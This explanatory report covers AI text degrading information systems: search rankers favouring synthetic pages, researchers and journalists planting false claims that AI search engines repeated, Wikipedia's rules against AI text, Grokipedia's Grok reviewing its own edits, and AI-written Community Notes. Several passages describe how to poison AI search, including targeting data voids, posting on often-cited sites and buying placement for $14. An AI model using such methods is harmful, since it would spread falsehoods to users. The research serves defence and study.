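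Huang and colleagues suggest that rankers come to prefer machine text by learning a shortcut to relevance. In MS MARCO, passages that people marked as relevant are on average more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific vocabulary. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a ranker that learns to use such features as a sign of relevance will also favor machine text. However, predictability alone had a correlation of only about −0.02 to −0.03 with the rankers' scores, which accounts for at most 0.1% of the variation. This fits with Xion and Nejdl's negative result and means that predictability can be only a small part of the shortcut, if the shortcut exists.

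Huang and colleagues reduced rankers' preference for AI text by choosing irrelevant training examples whose style matched the relevant ones, and also by removing from each passage's list of numbers the part that separates relevant from irrelevant passages by style. Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on a human-written collection, and it ranked the human version first 41.7% of the time and the machine version first 14.6% of the time. After they trained it on Llama 2's rewrite of the same collection, those figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. Without a correction like Huang and colleagues', developers who take new training examples from a web with more AI text could therefore strengthen their rankers' preference for it.

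An AI-written guide can therefore outrank the review it copied. The tests compared passages with the same meaning, so they are not evidence that rankers prefer false pages. Many of the rankers tested are research models from 2020 to 2022, and AI search companies disclose little about how they choose sources.

### A search index filled with synthetic pages

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company Naver examined what happens when AI-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, each with a human-checked answer, and collected ten web pages per query through Google. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 synthetic pages for each query, basing each page on a random selection of the ten originals. The researchers told it to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting pages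 to rank highly, and to include rare keywords from the originals.

Yu and colleagues ran 20 rounds, each adding one synthetic page per query to the pool, so the synthetic share rose from zero to 67%. They compared BM25 with an AI ranker. A language model answered the queries using the top ten pages, and another model compared its answers with the human-checked ones.

| Synthetic pages per query | Share of pool | Share of top ten, keyword ranker | Share of top ten, AI ranker | Answer accuracy, keyword ranker | Answer accuracy, AI ranker |
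|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

With five synthetic pages among fifteen, a random draw would put 3.3 of them in the top ten. The two rankers put in 4.3 and 4.5. This mix is the closest to today's web, since 33% is the upper end of current estimates of the synthetic share of English pages. By the last round, about 80% of the top ten was synthetic with either ranker, as were 82% to 87% of the pages cited in the answers. The AI ranker selected slightly fewer synthetic pages than BM25 in the last round, although Yu and colleagues write that it always selected more.

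Answer accuracy hardly moved. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" because, they argue, the search engine has lost its variety of sources while its scores look normal. But the AI judge found that 66.8% of the synthetic pages were correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, probably because each synthetic page combined several originals and so was more likely to include the answer. A shift to pages that are more often correct should raise accuracy, but the gain was two and a half points at most, and with the keyword ranker it had disappeared by the last round.

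The synthetic pages were also redundant in Bara's sense, except for anything GPT-5-nano remembered from its training. A reader who saw ten results could not easily have noticed this redundancy.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment had no feedback loop. Every synthetic page came from the original ten, never from earlier synthetic pages or the search engine's answers, so the 20 rounds only increased the amount of synthetic text. The experiment measures how much a ranker amplifies AI text in one pass, but not whether errors grow from one pass to the next.

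The language models also all came from one family. GPT-5-nano wrote the pages, ranked them and answered the questions, and the larger GPT-5-mini judged the results. The human-checked answers limited the judge's errors, but the ranker may have favoured text in its own style. BM25 has no such bias and selected nearly as many synthetic pages, so that bias cannot be the main explanation. The keywords in the SEO instructions are a more likely explanation.

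In a second test, the synthetic pages were meant to mislead. One step wrote an engaging draft without using the originals, and another replaced its facts with plausible false ones. These pages did far worse, taking 14% of BM25's top ten when they made up a third of the pool, 24% at half and 19% at two thirds. With the AI ranker, their share stayed below 0.1% throughout. The answering model rarely cited the ones that got past BM25, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

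The AI ranker probably excluded the misleading pages for some reason other than falsehood, such as their clickbait style or a poor match with the query. The judge found 38% of these pages correct, and the ranker excluded those as thoroughly as the rest. A well-written page with one wrong number might rank much higher, but the experiment did not include one.

### False claims on live search engines

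*The AI Slop Loop* (Ray, 2026) describes a false claim that apparently spread without anyone planting it. In 2025, the search marketing specialist Lily Ray asked the AI search engine Perplexity for recent news about her field. The answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", supposedly a major change to how Google ranks pages. There had been no such update. Perplexity cited articles from two marketing agencies' blogs, and Ray identified these articles as AI-generated.

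She suspects that one AI-written article invented the update and that automated websites copied it until the claim had several sources. This would be a real loop like the one in the battery example, but she calls it a working theory and did not trace which site copied which. There is also no record of when the first article appeared, so it is unknown how fast the claim spread.

Ray then ran her own test. In January 2026 she published an AI-written article about another imaginary Google update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented the update as real, although her page was the only source for it at the time. When asked about the pizza, they linked it to Google's actual trouble with pizza-related queries in 2024.

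Ray's site has a strong reputation in her field, which might have helped, so the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried the same thing on his personal website, which had few visitors. His February 2026 article, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, describes how he spent 20 minutes writing a page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that his page had no competition because almost nobody had ever searched for the topic.

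These stories show that it can happen, but not how often. Liu and colleagues ran a larger test on ten AI search platforms, six Chinese-language and four English-language, including ChatGPT and Perplexity. They first recorded which websites each platform cited when answering 120 questions. In April 2026 they drafted articles with ChatGPT, edited them by hand and published them on nine sites that the platforms often cite and that accept posts from ordinary users. Each article contained markers (phrases or numbers that existed nowhere else) so that the researchers could recognise their material in an answer.

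The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion in an existing debate about technology. Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms cited an article about the concept, but only three cited one about the product and three cited one about the opinion. From the day a platform first cited an article on a topic, 62.9% of its answers about the concept cited one, compared with 36.4% for the product and 18.8% for the opinion. Markers appeared in 32.2% of the answers about the concept but in fewer than 5% of the others. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker, which is less alarming than the headline figure of eight platforms out of ten.

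Liu and colleagues tried ten more invented topics, including food, shops and entertainment, with three posts for each. Nine of the topics produced a citation or marker on between three and eight platforms, and the tenth produced none. In the main test, DeepSeek cited no articles, and Qwen cited the product and the opinion but never the concept, so an error that is common in one search engine may be absent from another.

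The weak result for the opinion topic suggests that existing pages are one natural defence. People had already written a great deal about the debate, so the new articles had to compete with that material. The invented concept had no such competition, a situation specialists call a data void. Liu and colleagues caution that their topics also differed in the kind of question asked, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of competition.

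The choice of website also mattered. In all five comparisons about little-known places, an article on a frequently cited site appeared in answers before a matching article on a rarely cited one. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week. Those posts had to compete with the researchers' other article, whereas Germain, who succeeded on his own site, had an empty topic. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) also found that visibility mattered. They published one page on each of 56 empty or sparsely covered topics and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The pages appeared in 31% of responses overall, and in 42.3% when they were on an established website or a new one that the researchers had submitted for indexing.

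Publishing more articles about a topic also increased its citations, though less than proportionally. Liu and colleagues published between 1 and 20 articles about each of six invented topics on the Chinese site Sohu. The topic with one article received 24 citations and the topic with 20 received 128. Each topic had a different number of articles, so part of the difference may come from the topics.

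Vendors already sell this kind of publishing. Liu and colleagues paid one $14 to promote an invented research method. The vendor placed 13 posts on five websites within 28 minutes, and an hour later the Chinese AI search engine Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

### Who noticed and how long the claims lasted

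The faster errors spread, the less time checkers have to correct them. The main test by Liu and colleagues was slower than the purchase. Doubao cited the invented concept after a day, ChatGPT and the Chinese platform Wenxin after three to five days, and some platforms later. If people or automated websites turn such answers into new pages, a cycle could take days instead of weeks. With a one-day cycle and the earlier illustrative numbers, the checkers' deadline would fall from 5.6 weeks to 5.6 days. The actual growth factor is unknown because nobody has measured how many new pages each answer leads to.

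The people who caught these errors mostly knew the truth beforehand. Ray knew the "Perspectives" update was false because Google had not named its core updates in years and a real one would have filled her inbox. The people who planted the claims had invented them. Such checks are highly independent but cover very little, since they work only when someone who knows better happens to ask.

Users' ordinary scepticism offers little protection against planted pages. Guerra and colleagues varied the tone of their questions from excited to sceptical and found only a slight effect on how often the planted page appeared. The search engines added a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. An answer also hides signs that users could see in a list of search results, such as an odd mix of unknown blogs.

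Some systems did check their sources. ChatGPT repeated Ray's pizza story but noted that it didn't match Google's official communications. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that an AI Overview had presented "Kyloren syndrome", from a parody paper, as a real disease. ChatGPT's search had identified the parody, and Perplexity had not cited the paper. In March 2026, Ray watched a more capable ChatGPT model, available only to paying users, add the names of two known experts to its searches and restrict some searches to those experts' sites. This reduces copying from unknown blogs but makes the answer depend on two people.

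The companies' responses were limited. After Ray complained publicly about the "Perspectives" claim, Perplexity's chief executive referred it to his head of search. Google told the BBC that data voids can lower the quality of results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten platforms, and six acknowledged them, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google. It is unknown whether any of these steps reduced the rate at which new false claims get through.

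How long a claim lasts depends on what happens to the page and its copies. The "Perspectives" articles stayed online, and months later, in 2026, Ray could still get ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode to describe the update. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item, says that AI Overviews was still repeating the hot-dog claim on 24 February, but this is weak evidence that the claim lasted beyond that date.

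Deleting the page helps only partly. Liu and colleagues removed all their articles on day 11 of a 15-day test. Citations fell, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles on the invented concept until the test ended, probably from a stored copy or an outdated index. Ray deleted her pizza article because other websites had begun to cover it and automated feeds were spreading it. Deleting the original after it has spread does not remove the copies and may make them harder to recognise as copies.

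Publicly debunking a false claim sometimes works better than deleting it. According to NDTV, chatbots began to change their answers about an invented eye disease after the researcher behind it wrote about her experiment. A debunking article gives the search engine something true to retrieve, so it can correct answers without anyone retraining the model or removing the false page. But journalists will debunk very few of the false claims online.

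### What an accuracy score leaves out

The planted claims come from a part of the web where errors are easiest to insert, so they can't show how reliable AI search is on ordinary questions. The New York Times commissioned an audit of Google's AI Overviews that comes closer to measuring that. The AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

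Over the same period, the answers became harder to verify. Oumi called a correct answer "ungrounded" if the linked pages did not fully support it. Ungrounded answers made up 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February. Together, the figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%, although overall accuracy rose.

Google said that the study had "serious holes". One weakness is the extrapolation from these questions to everyday searches. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) derives 616 million wrong answers a day by assuming five trillion Google searches a year, an AI Overview on half of them and an error rate of 9%. But people search for shops, films and websites as well as obscure facts, and no one outside Google knows the error rate for that mixture. This problem has less effect on the change in the share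 of ungrounded answers, which compares the same kind of test at two dates, although something other than the new model may have changed in between.

Even if a linked page fully supports a claim, it may not be independent evidence. An AI Overview could say the battery lasts ten hours, link to a guide that says the same and count as perfectly grounded. Links can also hide where a claim came from. When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools, the tools invented some links and cited syndicated or copied versions of news articles, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

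A search engine's accuracy can stay the same even when its sources are no longer independent, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that ten pages answer a question, that each has a 70% chance of being right, and that the search engine answers from one of them at random. It will be right 70% of the time whether the pages report ten separate tests or all repeat the result of one. If the tests are separate, the chance that all ten pages are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, so another page will almost always contradict a wrong one. If the pages are copies, that chance is 30%, and readers see no disagreement that could alert them to the error.

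A search engine that compares the pages would be more than 70% accurate with separate tests, so its accuracy should fall as copies replace them. But other factors can hide the fall. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the synthetic pages were correct more often than the pages they displaced, which could have offset the damage. The queries also came from a collection released in 2016, so the answering model may have been trained on many of the answers. These effects cannot be separated using an accuracy score alone.

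Benchmarks favour settled facts with plenty of good sources, because someone has to know the right answer before a benchmark can include a question. A false claim spreads most easily where nobody has published the truth yet. Human-checked answers make a benchmark quite independent as an external signal, but its coverage is poor where copying does the most harm. An AI search engine could score above 90% on SimpleQA and still repeat most new false claims about obscure gadgets.

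Independence would have to be measured separately from the number of websites cited, because several sites can share an owner or carry the same invented story. Liu and colleagues found that between 20.5% and 70.8% of each platform's citations went to just 20 sites. Some platforms also relied on sites that shared their owner. Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from sites owned by or closely affiliated with its parent company, ByteDance, 13.5 times the share those sites had on other platforms. Liu and colleagues suggest that search engines could limit how much any one site contributes, consider a page's provenance and check for groups of similar pages that appear at the same time, but they did not test these measures. A limit per site would not have caught the posts that the researchers bought for $14, because the vendor had spread one invented story over five websites.

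## Encyclopedias with many, few or no human editors

An AI search engine usually finds a false page only after somebody has published it. The people who run an encyclopedia can step in earlier, by refusing the text or deleting it. Their decisions affect more than their own readers, because AI search engines answer from encyclopedia articles, and the journalist Stephen Harrison wrote in 2023 that developers had trained every large language model up to then on Wikipedia text.

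Three encyclopedias differ in who checks their articles. English Wikipedia has a large community of volunteers. Greenlandic Wikipedia had one active administrator when Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, decided in 2025 to close it. On Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, the language model Grok writes articles and accepts or rejects corrections.

### English Wikipedia and the cost of deleting

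Researchers at Princeton University estimated that people had used AI to create about 5% of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. In some of these, AI had probably only helped with the writing, while others promoted businesses or political interests. Wiki Education, which trains new editors, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that its staff found more and more text with signs of AI in participants' articles in the first half of 2025. They did not think this was necessarily a problem, but in January 2026 the organisation warned that the sources cited in chatbot text often failed to support it. These errors take time to find because the sources are real and somebody has to read them.

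Wikipedia's editors normally discuss an article for a week before deleting it. One editor argued in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that this fails when people can generate bogus articles much faster than editors can delete them. In August 2025 the editors therefore agreed that an administrator may delete some AI-written articles at once. According to a summary on Slashdot, the signs that qualify an article include a leftover chatbot reply, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". They also include false citations, either to papers that don't exist or to unrelated ones, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

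These signs mostly identify careless users. Someone who deletes the chatbot's greeting and checks that the cited papers exist can still publish a wrong article. The rule also shortens only part of the delay, since an editor has to notice the article first. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded the volunteer clean-up project WikiProject AI Cleanup, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" and noted that AI articles sent through the ordinary procedure still stay up for a week.

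In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline on AI-generated text, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to the magazine Information Age. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the earlier guideline only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch, whereas the new one also covers text added to existing articles. Editors may still ask a language model for small corrections to their own writing or use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. For translations, TechYes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban* notes that they must know the original language well enough to confirm that the result is accurate.

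A ban does not make AI text easier to recognise. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* quotes the guideline's warning that some people "may have similar writing styles to LLMs". Before rejecting a text, editors should therefore check whether it complies with Wikipedia's content policies and look at the author's recent edits. They still have to compare the text with sources, which is slow.

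The most effective change may be to let editors skip this work. Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows editors to undo a series of a user's edits without reviewing each one, once they have established that the user has a history of AI use. If the user has added 200 passages and properly checking each one takes 15 minutes, checking them all would take 50 hours, but undoing them might take a few minutes. Anyone who wants to restore a passage must first check it. According to the same page, this may mean confirming that the sources are reliable and support the text, that the material belongs in the article and that it does not violate copyright.

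This increases the number of errors removed each week without adding checkers, but it also removes good text. If 60 of the 200 passages were wrong, the editors would also remove 140 sound ones, and some of those might never return. This loss matters less to an encyclopedia with seven million articles than to a small one.

Software helps the volunteers decide which edits to check. Since December 2025 an automatic filter has flagged edits that might contain AI text, and since September 2026 it has also flagged citations that might come from a chatbot. On 24 September 2026 Wikipedia switched on another tool for all editors of its English edition, which displays a warning when someone pastes text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata. This tool can handle the volume of edits, but its coverage is narrow because a user can remove the metadata or retype the text.

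### Greenlandic Wikipedia and its one administrator

Machine translation systems learn from texts that exist in two languages and from ordinary text in each. English has so much of both that a thousand bad articles make almost no difference. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers and far less text online. For one pairing of Greenlandic with another language, researchers presented the first partly hand-aligned collection of parallel texts only in 2025.

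The Greenlandic Wikipedia looks like an excellent source to developers who need text in that language, and this creates a loop. The loop can form even if the people involved are careful about everything except the language. Someone who doesn't speak Greenlandic publishes a machine-translated article. A developer collects the article as an example of Greenlandic and trains the next translation system on it. Another volunteer then uses that system to write more articles, which contain its errors.

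The loop is more dangerous in languages with little text online. If a language has 1,000 good pages online and volunteers add 1,000 bad translations, half of the available text is bad. In a language with ten million good pages, the same additions would make up about 0.01%. In the earlier example from Wang and colleagues, learning slowed when the share of real data fell below roughly one half.

According to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced on 12 September 2025 that a proposal to close the edition had succeeded. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Volunteers had used experimental Greenlandic translators and later tools such as Google Translate, and the output was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator,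 who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had been monitoring the site and deleting such text.

The committee member gave three reasons for closure: the risk of harm to the language, an apparently negative attitude in Greenland to the project, and the lack of real users. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

This is good evidence for the first half of the loop, in which machine translations fill an encyclopedia, but it is not evidence that later translation systems learned from these pages and got worse as a result. That is plausible, because developers widely use Wikipedia for training, but confirming it would require knowing what a system such as Google Translate trained on, and ideally retraining it without those pages.

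The administrator's checks were independent of the translation software and could detect errors that most Wikipedia volunteers would miss. Someone who can't read Greenlandic can confirm that a cited book exists but can't tell whether the sentence citing it makes sense. English Wikipedia's rule for translators would not have helped, because it relies on editors who know both languages. A second translation program would have been a poor substitute for the administrator if it had learned from the same pages.

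Reviewing capacity was probably not the main problem either. If ten machine-written articles arrive each week and each takes 20 minutes to judge, one fluent speaker can review them all in 3 hours and 20 minutes. But deletion only makes an encyclopedia smaller, and Greenlandic Wikipedia also needed people to write good articles, which would have raised the share of sound text, and people to take over when the administrator stopped.

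Tens of thousands of native Greenlandic speakers could have recognised the nonsense at a glance, but very few took part. Closing the edition prevents new errors there, but developers may still hold copies of the old pages, and Greenlandic speakers lose one place where they could have published better text.

### Grokipedia and an AI that edits itself

Grokipedia started with 885,279 entries, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compared the whole site with Wikipedia. Some articles were copied from Wikipedia, with a note giving the original licence, and Grok wrote others. Musk said this was intentional and that his team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. The paper found that the articles under Wikipedia's licence were on average 90% similar to the originals.

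Those copies include years of work by human checkers. But if a Wikipedia editor corrects an error after Grokipedia copied the article, the error stays on Grokipedia until Grok changes it.

Readers have been able to suggest changes since November 2025. According to TechYes' *Grokipedia update editing mess*, a reader highlights a passage, clicks a button and fills in a form with a summary of the change, and can add new wording and sources. Grok reviews the suggestion and, if it approves, makes the change itself. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, the journalist Charlie Savage (2026) recounts that an experienced Wikipedia editor who had submitted over 100 suggestions told him the task was to persuade the AI to change its mind.

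Grok was soon reviewing mostly its own suggestions. A Tow Center analysis published in the Columbia Journalism Review in February 2026 found that AI-generated suggestions overtook human ones in December 2025 and made up more than three quarters of proposed changes. The same model could now write an article, propose a correction, approve it and make the change. A second check by Grok may catch slips, especially if it searches for new sources, but it is likely to miss errors that come from the model itself or from the sources it tends to use.

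xAI's case for this arrangement is partly about bias and partly about speed. Musk has called Wikipedia "woke" and an extension of "legacy media propaganda", and promised that Grokipedia would be a "massive improvement", a phrase that The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* quotes. Grok also resolved most suggestions within minutes, ThePrint reports, whereas volunteers may argue for a week. Some people who felt that Wikipedia had treated them unfairly liked the result. Alana Newhouse, who founded the magazine Tablet, noted in The New York Sun's *Grokipedia Is Misunderstood* that Grokipedia links to Tablet's articles and Wikipedia does not. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who often criticises it, found correct information about himself that Wikipedia lacked, but also invented errors.

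Critics answer that replacing the editors doesn't remove bias. The sociologist Taha Yasseri argued before the launch that a language model takes on biases from its training data, and that Wikipedia at least lets people see and correct its biases. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* acknowledges that Grok can find text on the web faster than human editors. But Grok relies on the open web, so commercial sites optimized to rank highly, apparent content farms and personal blogs appear next to traditional news outlets. This leaves Grokipedia exposed to the same planted pages that fooled AI search engines.

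### What studies of its sources found

Grokipedia's articles cite twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, but *What did Elon change?* found that a smaller share of Grokipedia's sources were reliable and a larger share unreliable. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. These are tiny numbers for an encyclopedia of its size, but English Wikipedia cited neither site. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes a count by Alexios Mantzarlis in which nearly 22% of Grokipedia articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia.

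*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 1,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors revise often, and added 200 pairs on core topics in September 2026. In both groups Grokipedia had fewer citations per 1,000 words than Wikipedia. Its total number of citations was still higher because its articles are much longer.

The two studies disagree about academic sources. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia relied on them more than Wikipedia did. *Epistemic Substitution* found that their share was lower on Grokipedia in 69% of the heavily revised pairs and 88% of the core pairs. The most likely explanation is the choice of articles, since the first study covered the whole site, including obscure topics for which Wikipedia may cite few scholars. The second study is probably the better guide for the subjects that most people look up.

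Some of the evidence on reliability depends on ratings by Wikipedia's own editors. Anyone who thinks those editors are biased has little reason to accept a score based on their judgement. Other errors can be identified without any rating. PolitiFact found that an article about the Canadian singer Feist had an added line saying her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 article. DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, found a false claim that her former research team had censored 22 million tweets. These examples show that Grok's checks miss plain mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate because journalists chose which pages to examine.

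### When the editing stopped

In March 2026 Grokipedia stopped carrying out readers' suggestions, and in late April Grok stopped reviewing them and stopped changing articles. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) made this public on 5 August. The suggestion form still worked, so readers kept submitting corrections that Grok did not review. PPC Land (2026) reports 13,002 unresolved human suggestions. Updates resumed in September.

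The time needed to correct an error therefore went from minutes to months, without warning to the people reporting it. Because Grok both wrote and curated the articles, the freeze also stopped it from adding new errors to existing ones, but other systems could still copy the old errors.

In January 2026, The Guardian reported that ChatGPT's model at the time, GPT-5.2, often cited Grokipedia. The Verge found that Google's AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini also used it, as did Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, mainly for obscure or very specific questions, where data voids are most likely.

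Grokipedia's reach has varied a lot. A case study by the firm SEO Engico put its traffic from Google Search at 19 clicks in November 2025 and about 3.2 million a month by January 2026. In early February its visibility dropped sharply in ordinary results and in Google's AI answers. Such a ranking change can reduce the copying of thousands of errors at once, even if nobody at Google identifies any of them. It can also be reversed, and Grokipedia's traffic has since recovered and fallen again.

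Wikipedia's editors have rejected Grokipedia as a source, partly because of circular sourcing. Grok probably trained on Wikipedia (LSE Impact Blog, 2025), so the rule closes one route by which a mistaken Wikipedia sentence could pass through Grok into Grokipedia and then be cited in Wikipedia to support itself.

### How many checkers are enough

The number of human checkers needed depends on how much text arrives and how long each check takes. Checking Grokipedia's six million articles once, at an hour per article and 2,000 working hours a year, would occupy 3,000 people for a year. English Wikipedia is about as large, but people wrote most of it, and a person who writes from a source has to find and read it first, so the number of checkers grew with the amount of text. AI can add text without adding people who have read the sources. English Wikipedia's rules against AI text are in part an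 attempt to restore the link between the two.

Greenlandic Wikipedia suggests that checking must also continue when somebody leaves. Suppose each fluent checker has a 20% chance of quitting in any year and nobody replaces them. A single checker has a 33% chance of remaining after five years. With five checkers, the chance that at least one remains is 86%, if they decide independently. Even a very small edition therefore needs several competent people, although one could do the weekly work.

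Having many checkers is not enough if they have no authority. Thousands of reader suggestions had no effect on Grokipedia while Grok was inactive. Wikipedia's volunteers can delete text themselves and resist the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. In June 2025 the Foundation began testing AI-written article summaries, and it halted the rollout that month after editors objected.

However, the three encyclopedias differ in too many other ways to show the minimum number of human editors needed. Greenlandic Wikipedia's worst errors were in the language itself, which few outsiders could judge. English Wikipedia has had more than twenty years to develop rules and attract people who enforce them. Grokipedia has an owner with strong views about what it should contain, and McGrady, a critic quoted by CJR, calls it "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". If some of its slant is deliberate,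 that part is not drift, and more checkers who answer to the same owner would not correct it.

xAI could separate these explanations with an experiment. It could give independent human editors the power to accept or reject suggestions on a random sample of Grokipedia's articles and leave Grok in charge of the rest. Outside experts who did not know which articles belonged to which group could then count the factual errors in both. The owner, the language and the original text would be the same, so a difference in errors would show how much the human editors had contributed.

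## Community Notes written by AI and approved by people

On Grokipedia, one AI model writes articles and approves changes to them. On the social network X, AI systems may write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts, but only people can approve the notes.

X, then called Twitter, started the Community Notes programme in January 2021. Volunteers write notes with links to sources, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems, and Meta has stopped using professional fact-checkers in the United States.

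### The scoring rule

With a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could approve whatever it liked. X's algorithm instead looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and explains each one as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without anyone entering the rater's politics, and represents it as a number. Negative values usually correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). A note appears under the post only if its helpfulness term passes a threshold. X's documentation has long given 0.40 as the basic threshold, though X can change it and also applies other checks.

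Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Everyone on the right rates a note 1 and everyone on the left rates it 0. With h for the note's helpfulness and v for its viewpoint, this gives

0.5 + h + v = 1
0.5 + h − v = 0

so h = 0 and v = 0.5. Viewpoint explains the ratings completely and leaves nothing for helpfulness. The size of each camp makes no difference here. With 90 raters on the right and 10 on the left, the note has 90% support and still scores zero.

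| Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Reaches 0.40? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Just |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

The real algorithm also shrinks every helpfulness score towards zero, most strongly when a note has few ratings. If n raters score a note on average a points higher than the other terms predict, its helpfulness is na/(n + λ), where λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. With a = 0.5 and, for illustration, λ = 5, the score is 0.25 after five ratings and reaches 0.40 only after 20. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

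### Letting AI write the notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argued for letting AI write notes. They argued that people trust a note because of who evaluated it, regardless of who wrote it. AI could therefore write more notes faster without making the programme less legitimate, as long as only people rated them. They said human writers would still be better at covering breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on context. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X.

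They also listed four risks. AI might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, human writers might lose interest, the notes might converge on one bland style, and the number of notes might overwhelm the raters.

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can build one, and X labels AI writers' notes as AI-generated. A new writer must pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is its approved notes minus its rejected ones, divided by all its recent notes. When X calculates this rate over two weeks, it leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

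The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), whose staff run Community Notes. One model predicts which posts could get an approved note. Two versions of Grok research those posts and write drafts, and other AI models reject weak drafts. After notes are submitted, another program monitors their ratings and withdraws those that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

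Miller and colleagues report that the writer's broadest feed contained roughly 683,000 posts over four weeks in June 2026. The first model passed about 117,000 of them. The writer submitted notes on about 9,000, and 946 of those posts got an approved note. Raters decide which notes appear, but they saw this writer's notes on only 1.3% of the posts, after AI had done most of the selecting.

### More than half of the visible notes

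According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and 13.9% of those that appeared. The think tank expected AI to write 10 to 20% of notes by mid-2026. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that appeared in the first three weeks of May. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of all notes and 52% of those that appeared.

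Miller and colleagues report that 86% more notes appeared per day in September 2026 than a year earlier, and they describe the AI notes as adding to human work. But their figures also suggest a small drop in human notes. If the Community Writer's 52% share in June still held in September, all other writers together produced 0.48 × 186, or about 89 visible notes for every 100 before AI writers arrived. Some of those 89 came from other AI systems, so the human decline would be larger than 11%. These figures don't show that AI caused the decline. Indicator reports that contributors, notes and ratings had all fallen in the three months after Grok's launch, when users could ask Grok directly whether a post was true.

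Whether raters prefer AI notes depends on which notes are compared. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) and R Street counted all notes on the platform. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same set of posts.

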